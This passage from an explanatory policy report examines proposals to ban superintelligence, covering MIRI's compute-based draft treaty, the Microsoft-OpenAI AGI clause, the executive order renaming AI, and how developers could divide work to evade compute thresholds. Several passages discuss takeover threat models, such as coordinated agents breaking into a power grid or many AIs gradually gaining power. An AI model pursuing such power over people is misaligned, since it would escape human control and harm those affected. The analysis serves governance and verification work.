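| Outcome | After training, from simulations | Conclusively, only a catastrophe | Argue that nobody has shown the system could do it |

### A draft treaty that combines definitions

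Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. They proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. Their draft defines superintelligence by outcome, as an AI so superhuman that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But inspectors would never have to prove that a system met this definition, because the draft's working rules are mostly about inputs:

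- Nobody may use more than 10^24 operations to train a model, or more than 10^23 to train an existing model further.
- Developers must declare smaller runs above 10^22 operations and accept monitoring.
- Owners of more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips must keep them in declared facilities that inspectors can monitor.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Someone who hid a cluster of that size could not quickly train a forbidden model with it, and a cluster large enough to do so would be much harder to hide.

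The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Restricting activity addresses a weakness of a fixed compute threshold, which becomes ten times too generous if a discovery makes training ten times more efficient. But this is the most intrusive part of the draft. The chip rule would already affect university laboratories and small companies, since sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. The research rule could stop a mathematician with a laptop from publishing an idea, and inspectors would find it very difficult to detect that kind of work.

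MIRI's training limit is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders and Casar bill. The bill would use its figure to decide which systems to pause and license, while MIRI's limit would be meant to keep everyone well away from a point that nobody can locate.

### Nuclear precedents and an objection from a lawyer

In 2025 Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI governance, criticised proposals for an AGI ban that define the forbidden systems by their outcome. If the law forbids whatever might lead to human extinction, she argued, developers can always say that their system is something else, and regulators can prove them wrong only after the harm has occurred. She thought nuclear treaties worked because they controlled concrete precursors rather than simply forbidding weapons that might end civilisation, and she wanted similarly concrete limits for AI.

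The Non-Proliferation Treaty never defines "nuclear weapon". Most International Atomic Energy Agency inspections serve that treaty, and the inspectors treat eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough that they can't rule out a bomb. They can weigh plutonium without knowing what its owner intends. A treaty can evidently leave its main prohibition vague if its inspectors have something definite to measure. The MIRI draft would work the same way.

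The comparison is weaker on one point. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and has changed fairly little, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. An AI treaty would need someone with the authority to revise its compute limits, and governments would fight over each revision.

One reply to Hernandez is that campaigners don't have to use statutory language. Campaigners against drunk driving didn't use "0.08 percent" as their slogan. Legislators chose that blood-alcohol limit later, and most American states can also prosecute a driver who is below it but visibly impaired. Similarly, a person can sign a call to ban superintelligence and leave the definition to drafters. This is a good defence of a petition, but it doesn't help a criminal bill, which a court would have to apply to actual people. The Sanders and Casar bill uses broad phrases that are close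 to a campaigner's language.

A ban that relies on a precise proxy can miss its target. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. Besides naming specific models, the law banned semi-automatic rifles with a detachable magazine and at least two features from a list that included a pistol grip, a folding stock, a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers complied by removing the bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, but the rifles they went on selling fired the same bullets at the same rate, which was what had worried Congress.

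This is a problem with poor proxies more than with proxies in general. A bayonet mount contributes almost nothing to a rifle's danger, so manufacturers gave up very little by removing it. Training compute contributes a great deal to what a model can do, so a developer that uses less usually gets a weaker model, at least until its methods improve. The same law also banned new magazines holding more than ten rounds, which do more to make such guns deadly, although older magazines remained legal and plentiful.

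A law can also set a numerical limit for routine enforcement and keep a broader rule for conduct that falls below it, as states do with drivers. The Sanders and Casar bill is structured somewhat like this, combining a pause defined by a number with a broad permanent ban. Its weakness is that a regulator might never be able to show that the ban applied, although it could measure whether the pause did.

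### The clause against circumvention

The sponsors also promise penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. The word "attempts" partly solves the problem of timing, because prosecutors could act before a superintelligence was finished. To prove an attempt in American courts, they would generally have to show that a person intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. A company that had told investors it was building superintelligence would have supplied some of that proof, so its lawyers would have good reason to recommend calling the work something else.

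"Circumvent" is harder to interpret. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 operations may be avoiding the law or obeying it, like the factory that emits 99 tonnes. The sponsors' summaries don't specify how a court should decide which, or whether a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew circumvention was illegal. Congress had to amend the structuring law to settle the question of knowledge after the Ratzlaf ruling. A workable clause would probably have to require intent to evade the limit, as the structuring law does, and enforcing it would probably require access to company emails and plans that discuss the limit.

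The bill is unlikely to test any of this soon. It faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), although several current employees of AI companies endorsed it. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger of superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

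Sanders and Casar said the bill should be a priority for Democrats if they won both chambers in the November 2026 elections. But newly elected members don't take their seats until the old Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law lapses then, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", so a future Congress would probably need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to pass the bill over his veto.

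## How are the names for advanced AI already changing?

A ban on superintelligence requires people to agree roughly on what the word means. Its meaning was already shifting when Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. AI companies have used several names for what they hope to build. Six days after the bill was introduced, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence".

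### What the companies call their goal

For years the usual name was AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed replacing the term "AGI" with "powerful AI" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thought "AGI" was imprecise and had picked up science-fiction baggage and hype. By "powerful AI" he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could work alone for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. That comes close to the superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute's statement would prohibit, though someone who knew only the name would expect much less. However, Amodei included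 the full description in the essay, which he wrote a year before the statement appeared.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta chose the term "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. He promised everyone an AI that would help them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that wanted to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work. The word "personal" describes who would use the system but not how capable it would be.

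Mustafa Suleyman set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025 and called its aim "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that always serves people and has limits on its autonomy. He rejected the idea of a race to AGI and wanted systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. But a machine that beats doctors at diagnosis and can do little else is not superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains. Adding "humanist" makes the goal sound safer, while the diagnosis example extends "superintelligence" to systems that meet a much lower standard.

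OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has used several terms for what the company is trying to build. In January 2025 he wrote that it was starting to aim beyond AGI, for superintelligence, and in June he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. In August he told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term, partly because companies and individuals define it differently. In October he announced plans for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said OpenAI might fail completely, but that the public should know about the plan because its possible impact was so large.

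"Automated AI researcher" is the least euphemistic of these names. It describes a job, so outsiders can ask whether a system does it. It also comes close to describing the recursive self-improvement that the Sanders and Casar bill targets, so OpenAI is very unlikely to have chosen it to escape such a ban.

For most of these firms, the word superintelligence seems to have carried more prestige than stigma. Meta and Microsoft named research groups after it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and raised billions of dollars under that name. Such companies compete for researchers and investors, and they evidently thought the word would attract both. The American government, by contrast, worked hard to avoid the word "torture" for its interrogation programme. Some executives kept the word superintelligence but added "safe",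 "personal" or "humanist", perhaps because they already felt it needed softening.

### A contract that depended on AGI

For almost seven years, money and legal rights under Microsoft and OpenAI's agreements depended on whether a system counted as AGI. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI.

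| Agreement | What counted as AGI, or who decided | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it | Microsoft's share of revenue, its exclusive rights and its access to research methods |
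| April 2026 | The payments no longer depend on AGI | Nothing in the payment terms |

The 2019 wording became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. The wording is almost identical to the charter's. It has the same weakness as "most domains" in the Sanders and Casar bill, because the parties could argue over what counts as most work and which humans to use for comparison.

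The 2023 definition came out through documents OpenAI gave to investors. Press accounts differ on whether it replaced the older definition. The report Willison cites says AGI would be achieved *only* when systems could generate those profits. Futurism, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes this as "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could declare in addition to ordinary AGI.

Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for it. A mediocre system with a billion subscribers might make $100 billion, while a brilliant one that OpenAI gave away would earn nothing. The test also depended on what the systems were *able* to earn, so someone would still have had to make a forecast.

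OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by delaying it, and before October 2025 only OpenAI could make the declaration, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so prematurely. Futurism reports that OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI on the release of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Some Microsoft executives had considered the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" from the start, but Microsoft accepted the terms because it was so far behind in AI in 2019.

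OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by early 2023 and was aiming for a return of $92 billion, according to planning documents described in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). A declaration of AGI would have put only part of that return at risk, because Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI.

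Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that an expert panel would check any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, and Suleyman announced his superintelligence team the following month. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. The agreement thus left a panel to judge whether AGI had been reached and added a numerical test for everyday use, much as MIRI's draft treaty does.

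That arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

Microsoft and OpenAI had expensive lawyers and close knowledge of the technology, but after trying to define AGI by a capability, then a sum of money, then a panel's judgement, they settled for a date and a cap. Lawmakers can't copy that solution, because a ban has to specify what it forbids. Microsoft could also be relied on to resist any reading of AGI that suited only OpenAI, whereas under a ban the developer would mainly face a regulator that knew less about the system.

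### Did companies change their language after summer 2026?

The safety incidents and ban proposals of summer 2026 gave companies a reason to stop advertising superintelligence. It is hard to tell whether they did, because nobody appears to have published a count of the terms they used before and after.

Amodei's recent writing avoids the word "superintelligence", at least in the passages that reporters have quoted. On 30 November he outlined "possible frontier AI legislation". His proposals included a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement and perhaps a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. These rules would apply to particular models and development steps, so the law would not need to define superintelligence. Amodei has preferred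 plainer terms since 2024, so his current wording doesn't show that events over the summer changed his mind.

Other executives have moved towards the term "super intelligence" for a reason unrelated to their research. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports that Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, corrected himself at a White House event to say "SI" instead of "AI". Executives who have used the term since then may simply be humouring the president, so their usage is weak evidence about whether the word has become shameful or remains attractive.

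### Executive Order 14434

Trump first asked his followers on social media to choose between "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, Axios, 2026) reports that on 22 September he told the United Nations he preferred "super", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake and it is not fake". A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

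The order's stated reason, according to the full text printed by Hindustan Times, is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the field got its name, and that they amplify human ingenuity as well as imitating it. It says the new term therefore "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. Hindustan Times also describes a political motive. Many Americans blamed AI for higher electricity prices and lost jobs, and in a Quinnipiac poll 71 percent wanted stricter guardrails and 73 percent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

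Under the order, agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Agencies do not have to change regulations, contracts or other documents they have already issued, and the order does not apply to statutes.

The order changes the technology's name but not which systems the name covers, because it uses the definition Congress had already given "artificial intelligence". That definition covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by humans and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. A spam filter qualifies, because it predicts which messages are junk. Trump had used the same definition in a January 2025 order, reproduced in the notes to U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. ·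 Chapter 119*, when he still called the technology artificial intelligence.

This may be temporary. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a statutory definition that "reflects the capabilities" it describes. He also had to consider whether it should modify, expand or replace the old one, and list the other laws that would need changing. A definition limited to the most capable systems would undo some of the dilution, while one as wide as the present one would put the dilution into law.

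The deadline was 28 November 2026. By the start of December, there was no public report that the adviser had delivered the proposal. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the order does not say whether anyone must publish it.

### The agencies and the SEC

Several agencies adopted the term during the autumn. The National Institute of Standards and Technology posted a notice that it was updating its communications. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, held a roundtable on "super intelligence" on 9 November. Its chair, Paul Atkins, spoke there of an extraordinary opportunity to make markets more efficient (Bulusu, 2026, *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*). The Food and Drug Administration began using the new terms a week later but told companies that the order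 imposed no new obligations.

Trump's claims about the order go beyond what its text supports. On 8 October he posted that the White House regarded anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", though he named no penalty. On 28 November he criticized the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for saying AI, and added that Atkins would "soon be making that term mandatory", without specifying for whom. The commission had announced no formal change by the next day, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*.

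The SEC could do something like this for listed companies. According to The Straits Times, the SEC can define terms and tell companies that a similar term would mislead investors. Its staff could also issue guidance and question companies that kept writing "AI" in their filings. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it in court as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

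A mandate would also make a company's statements to investors weaker evidence of intent under a future ban. If the SEC required every company with a chatbot to report its work on "super intelligence", a bank with an automated help desk would have to file the same kind of report as a developer of dangerous systems.

### A name that may not last

Arnold & Porter advised clients that the order "changes very little in the immediate future". The order does not amend any statute, impose duties on private companies or set penalties. A later president could revoke it, and only Congress can change the statutory definition.

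Congress may be reluctant to do so. The November 2026 elections left the Democrats with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The new name was only five weeks old by then, so the result is hardly a fair test of it, but voters evidently still cared about the issue.

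The public may ignore the term too. Simon Coghlan, a digital ethics lecturer at the University of Melbourne, doubts it will stick because it exaggerates what current systems can do, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Even on Fox News, Bream kept saying "AI" the day after Trump's complaint and remarked that "the questions are still the same" whatever people called the technology. Conservative commentators criticized or mocked the idea of making the term compulsory.

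The industry has some reason to support the change in names. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told the German broadcaster DW that developers have every interest in words like "super" and "hyper", though he regarded the whole thing as "just marketing". Government usage also spreads through routine paperwork. The law firm Arnold & Porter recommended that companies choose their terms carefully in proposals and filings, since agencies have orders not to acknowledge the old one. A contractor may start writing "SI" just to avoid trouble with an application.

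If the term "super intelligence" survives, it may lose its flattering tone. Pinker's euphemism treadmill predicts that people who dislike AI will come to dislike the term too. This could happen faster than it did with "enhanced interrogation", because most people encounter AI daily.

### How dilution affects a ban

Trump's order works as both euphemism and dilution. It gives an unpopular technology a more impressive name, one that campaigners had been trying to associate with danger. Walker of Axios reported that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the older concept, and the White House did not immediately answer her question. His public reasons concern the word "artificial". Dilution doesn't require intent, and there is no good evidence that he set out to weaken the campaign for a ban.

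Changes in naming would have little effect on a well-drafted law, because a statute can define its own terms. The Sanders and Casar bill defines "artificial superintelligence", and a court would apply that definition regardless of how an agency's website labeled a spam filter.

People usually don't define their terms in political arguments, so someone who calls for a ban on superintelligence may now face the reply that this would outlaw the software that reads X-rays. The reply is a quibble, but the campaigner has to spend time answering it. Pollsters face a similar problem, because a person who opposes a ban on "super intelligence" may be defending navigation apps. The government's two capitalized words sound the same as the older single word, so people can tell them apart only in writing.

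Because the term is ambiguous, supporters and opponents could each hear what they expected in Trump's speech to the United Nations. He promised that his government would "only encourage super intelligence". If the term means all AI, this was an ordinary promise to support an industry, but in the older sense he was promising to encourage what more than 71,000 people had asked governments to prohibit.

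Campaigners can avoid the disputed word "superintelligence". On 30 November Casar answered Amodei's proposals by writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." This describes the danger in ordinary language, and an executive order is unlikely to use the phrase for something like a spam filter. But campaigners who adopt it give up a word that Bostrom and others had spent more than a decade explaining, and "too powerful for humans to control" is even harder to test than "superintelligence".

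### "Weapon of mass destruction"

American law had already broadened another term for something people fear, "weapons of mass destruction". In 1948 a United Nations commission defined these as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with any future weapons of comparable destructive effect. In 1994 Congress wrote a much wider definition into the criminal code. It includes any "destructive device", a category that covers ordinary bombs, grenades and rockets with more than four ounces of propellant.

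Prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with using a weapon of mass destruction after he and his brother set off two pressure-cooker bombs at the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people. Ten years earlier, the American government had used the same phrase in its main public justification for invading Iraq. Congress understandably wanted severe federal penalties for terrorist bombings, but the legal term no longer distinguishes a weapon that could kill three people from one that could kill three hundred thousand.

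Trump went further in December 2025, when he designated illicit fentanyl and its main precursor chemicals as weapons of mass destruction. In the order, he described the drug as closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic and noted that two milligrams can kill. He told the attorney general to pursue traffickers and asked whether the military should lend resources. Like the order on super intelligence, this one could not amend the criminal statute.

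The comparison with a chemical weapon has some basis, as the deaths in the Moscow theatre showed. But under the general purpose criterion, whether a toxic chemical is a weapon depends on what someone intends to do with it. A dealer wants customers to survive and come back, even if he takes little care to keep them alive.

In one order, Trump stretched "weapon of mass destruction" to bring more condemnation on something he wanted to suppress, and in the other he stretched "Super Intelligence" to win more admiration for something he wanted to promote. The wider use of "weapon of mass destruction" has done little obvious harm to the taboo on nuclear weapons, probably because people can still say "nuclear weapon" and treaties use that narrower term. But "superintelligence" was itself the narrower term for the most dangerous kind of AI. If it comes to mean all AI, people who want to discuss that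 kind separately will need a new name for it.

### "Overwhelming superintelligence"

Raymond Arnold, a writer on AI risk, proposed such a name before the government's order. He was responding to a milder kind of dilution, in which people called systems superintelligent for being brilliant at some programming tasks while still unreliable at others. He suggested "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI so much more capable than humanity as a whole that people could not compete with it without becoming vastly more capable themselves.

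Arnold thought it was futile to defend the simple word, because many researchers will want to discuss systems somewhat smarter than people and will call them superintelligent whatever anyone else prefers. He argued that someone who wants to protect a specific concept should give it a clumsy name that nobody will use in casual conversation and that advertisers will have little reason to adopt.

Some readers thought Arnold was giving up on the established definition too soon. They objected that no existing system meets it, whereas a chess computer or even a calculator might qualify under the looser usage. Their case is strongest in law and public campaigning, where Bostrom's meaning already appears in widely read texts. Arnold was more concerned with conversations among researchers, where nobody can enforce a definition.

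Another objection to the word "overwhelming" was that whether an AI can overwhelm humanity depends on humanity's defences as well as the AI's intelligence, so a system need not be vastly smarter than everyone to be dangerous. One critic wanted separate terms for systems that people cannot control and systems that could quickly build uncontrollable ones, because the two call for different precautions. Arnold accepted that the term was fuzzy but thought its reference to defences was useful, because people can avoid being overwhelmed either by not building such a system or by making society harder to overpower.

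This is a drawback for a legislator, because the same model could count as overwhelming while computer security is weak and become lawful once defences improve, even if its developer changes nothing. The name also directs attention to single systems, although Arnold himself worried that large numbers of moderately superintelligent AIs, each harmless individually, could gradually gain power together.

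A rival suggestion was "takeover-capable AI", which describes the danger rather than the system's intelligence. It closely resembles the test in the British bill that ControlAI drafted, and it is similarly hard to prove that a system meets it. Both new names are too awkward to appeal to advertisers, but they may also put off the public. At least for now, a campaigner can put "Ban superintelligence" on a placard and expect people to have some idea of what it means.

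## Could the work be split so that no part counts as superintelligence?

A developer can avoid the definition of superintelligence without renaming anything, by describing the work as several smaller projects that each fall outside it. Bybee approved the CIA's interrogation methods partly by judging them one at a time, and Jane the woodcarver kept each withdrawal below the reporting limit. AI work is easy to divide because developers already build systems in parts, usually for ordinary engineering reasons.

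### Five ways to divide a programme

Suppose a company wants a system that outperforms people at most kinds of work. It could present the programme as separate projects in at least five ways:

- By training stage. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, which they call pre-training. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The company could treat these as two runs.
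- By model. It could build one model for mathematics, another for programming and a third for planning, each mediocre outside its own field.
- By model and surrounding software. A model on its own answers questions. Software that gives it memory, tools and other copies to delegate to may let it work alone for days, and the company could call that software an ordinary product.
- By company or country. One firm could do the pre-training and a firm elsewhere the rest.
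- By research purpose. The company could call part of the work "efficiency", part "safety" and part "science".

Dividing the work by purpose is the hardest split to dispute, because each label may be accurate. A method that halves the cost of training is efficiency research, and it also brings superintelligence closer. Safety researchers often need to study very capable models. The judges' test in the whaling case, whether a project's size and design fit its stated purpose, would be hard to apply here because nobody knows how large a model a safety team reasonably needs.

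### One model, counted two ways

Division by stage is the easiest to examine, because it only requires adding up compute. Suppose the threshold is 10^25 operations and a company trains one model using 6 × 10^24 for pre-training and later 5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. If the law counts each run separately, both are well below the threshold. If it adds them together, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is 10 percent above it.

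The existing laws count the compute from all the runs together. Crossing their thresholds triggers duties such as risk assessment rather than a ban, but a ban based on training compute would need to count it the same way.

Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count those operations. A model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider does to it afterwards, or pays someone else to do, counts as work on the same model. The company in the example is therefore over the threshold.

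It might not report that, however. The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider honestly believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. An estimate of 8.5 × 10^24 would fall just within that margin for a model that really took 1.1 × 10^25.

The general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses an AI system to write private training examples, it must count the computation used to produce them, including any it discards. If it merges two models, it must count the training of both. But it may leave out computation used for exploratory research that improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". That exception makes sense while people do the research. It will be harder to apply when an AI system runs the experiments and uses the results to design the next model.

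The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company that never planned to sell its most capable model could argue that the Act did not cover that model. The Commission closes part of this gap by treating a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for something essential to a product or service supplied to others.

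### When a second company does the later training

The Commission has a separate rule for a company that modifies someone else's model. As a guide, the company becomes the provider of the new version if its modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The new version's total computation then seems to include the original training, because under the guidelines a developer must count the training of any existing weights it builds on.

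| Who does the training | First run | Later training | Likely result under the EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company does both | 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24 | The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the company has the extra duties |
| A second, independent company does the later training | 6 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^24, or 83% of the first run | The second company becomes the provider and probably has the extra duties |
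| A second, independent company does the later training | 9 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24, or 22% of the first run | The total is again 1.1 × 10^25, but probably neither company has the extra duties |

The last case shows that there is a gap between the two rules. But without the one-third rule, thousands of small firms that adapt models for hospitals or banks might have the duties of a major developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could interpret the Act differently.

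*California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on advanced AI, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations, which includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on selected data), reinforcement learning or other material modification. The example model is far below this threshold. A model that used ten times as much computation in each stage would exceed it, but only because the law adds the stages together. The law also covers a developer that intends to use that much computation, so it applies before the last run is finished.

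California's law is less clear about work divided between companies. To decide which developers are "large", it adds up the revenue of companies under common control, but it doesn't expressly add up their computation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote it, copies California's threshold and counting rule. But it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so two firms that agreed to divide a training run might count as one developer, though a regulator would still have to prove the agreement.

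Neither state law adds much coverage of the software around a model. Companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, went further. Its definition of "post-training modification" included giving a model access to tools and combining it with other software, according to the California State Assembly's summary. That definition better describes where a system's abilities come from, but it would let a regulator ask about nearly any product that contains a powerful model.

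### Why training compute is a leaky measure

Even a law that adds up the compute from every training run can miss a capable model, because developers can get more capability from the same amount of training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much compute some of the methods for doing this save.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators account for a saving in computation of up to about ten times when a developer reuses a model in this or similar ways. The EU guidelines do not count the training of the existing model. New York's original act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to JD Supra. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed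 that provision.

Distillation doesn't fully escape a ban, because someone has to train the teacher first, and if the teacher is over the threshold, the developer has already broken the law. The difficulty arises when both models are below the threshold but the student is as capable as a model that would have exceeded it.

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers a question, for example by letting it reason longer or try many solutions and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace about 99 percent of the training computation. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26. The reduction in training can be larger for mathematics and programming, though it also takes a larger increase in computation per answer.

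The developer pays this cost every time it uses the model, so the method is far too expensive for a chatbot with a billion users but affordable for someone who wants good answers to a few very hard questions, such as how to design a better AI system. Using AI to design better AI is one of the uses that most worry supporters of a ban.

Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold a little more each year, even if nobody is trying to avoid it. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that their figures come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, so the exact numbers may be well off, but there is little doubt that the threshold weakens over time.

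Regulators can respond by counting more of the work towards the threshold or by lowering the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos favour counting more, including any fine-tuning that uses over 15 percent of the original training compute, roughly the point at which they find a statistically significant gain in performance. The Commission's one-third cutoff is more than twice as high, though it is used to decide who is responsible rather than what to count.

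### Drexler's services

These methods all produce a single model that is more capable than its training total suggests. The engineer Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that nobody needs a single general system. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes what he called "comprehensive AI services".

Drexler started from how engineers develop AI, whereas many writers had pictured superintelligence as one agent with its own goals that rewrites itself until it surpasses everyone. Engineers collect data, propose designs, run experiments and test the results, and software can increasingly do each of these limited tasks. Automating them one after another would speed up AI research enormously without any program having to rewrite itself.

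This research would produce services, such as translation or circuit design, each with a defined job and a limited budget of time and resources. One of the services would develop new services, so if no existing service could do a job, the system could produce one that did. Together, the services would be as general as a superintelligent agent, though each one would be narrow.

Drexler thought services would be safer than a single agent, because people could inspect each one and would decide how to combine them. He wasn't offering a way round a prohibition. But if he was right that services could together amount to superintelligence, a definition applied to one AI at a time could fail to cover it. The Sanders and Casar bill would ban an AI that exceeds human performance in most domains. A company with a thousand services, each superb in one domain, could say that it had no such AI.

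Critics replied that an agent that sees a whole problem would often beat a set of specialists, particularly at long projects such as running a business, so people would build agents anyway. The industry has since moved partly in that direction, and developers now sell general models that translate, write programs and answer legal questions, where Drexler's readers might have expected a separate product for each. A defender of Drexler could answer that a general model can still do bounded jobs, and that customers mostly give it one job at a time. That is true of much current use, but the boundary would then depend on what the customer asks for, which is even harder to write into a law about developers.

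### When are many agents one system?

Bostrom accepted that a large group of lesser minds could amount to a "collective superintelligence" if it was organised well enough. When AI developers talk about a system, they also include the other models that a model works with. On either view, a thousand agents that a company sets to work on one goal, with shared files and messages, are one system. If together they can break into a power grid, the harm to the victims is the same whether or not any single agent could have done it alone.

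A training threshold would not cover any of this. Copying a finished model takes no further training, so a company that runs a million copies has the same training total as one that runs a single copy.

However, the law should not treat every group of programs that work together as one system. Programs owned by different companies call on one another constantly, so many software companies would then count as part-owners of a superintelligence. Control seems a better criterion than cooperation. If one operator can give the agents a common goal and can stop them all, regulators should test them together, in the arrangement the operator uses.

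This test would cover a company's own collection of agents, but not capability that emerges from a market when a customer combines services bought from different sellers. Each seller could truthfully say that it had made only something limited. Prosecutors could perhaps charge the customer with building the whole system, but nobody else.

### Chips, power and buildings

Whatever a company calls its projects, it has to run them on physical machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts, and cites an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of them.

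*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing an international AI agreement. It divides enforcement into three parts: stopping misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding hidden chips.

They are fairly confident about monitored sites, where inspectors could combine cameras, power measurements and repeats of declared training runs, and could switch off the electricity if doubts remained. They also think regulators could track new chips, because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that leading AI chips need, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

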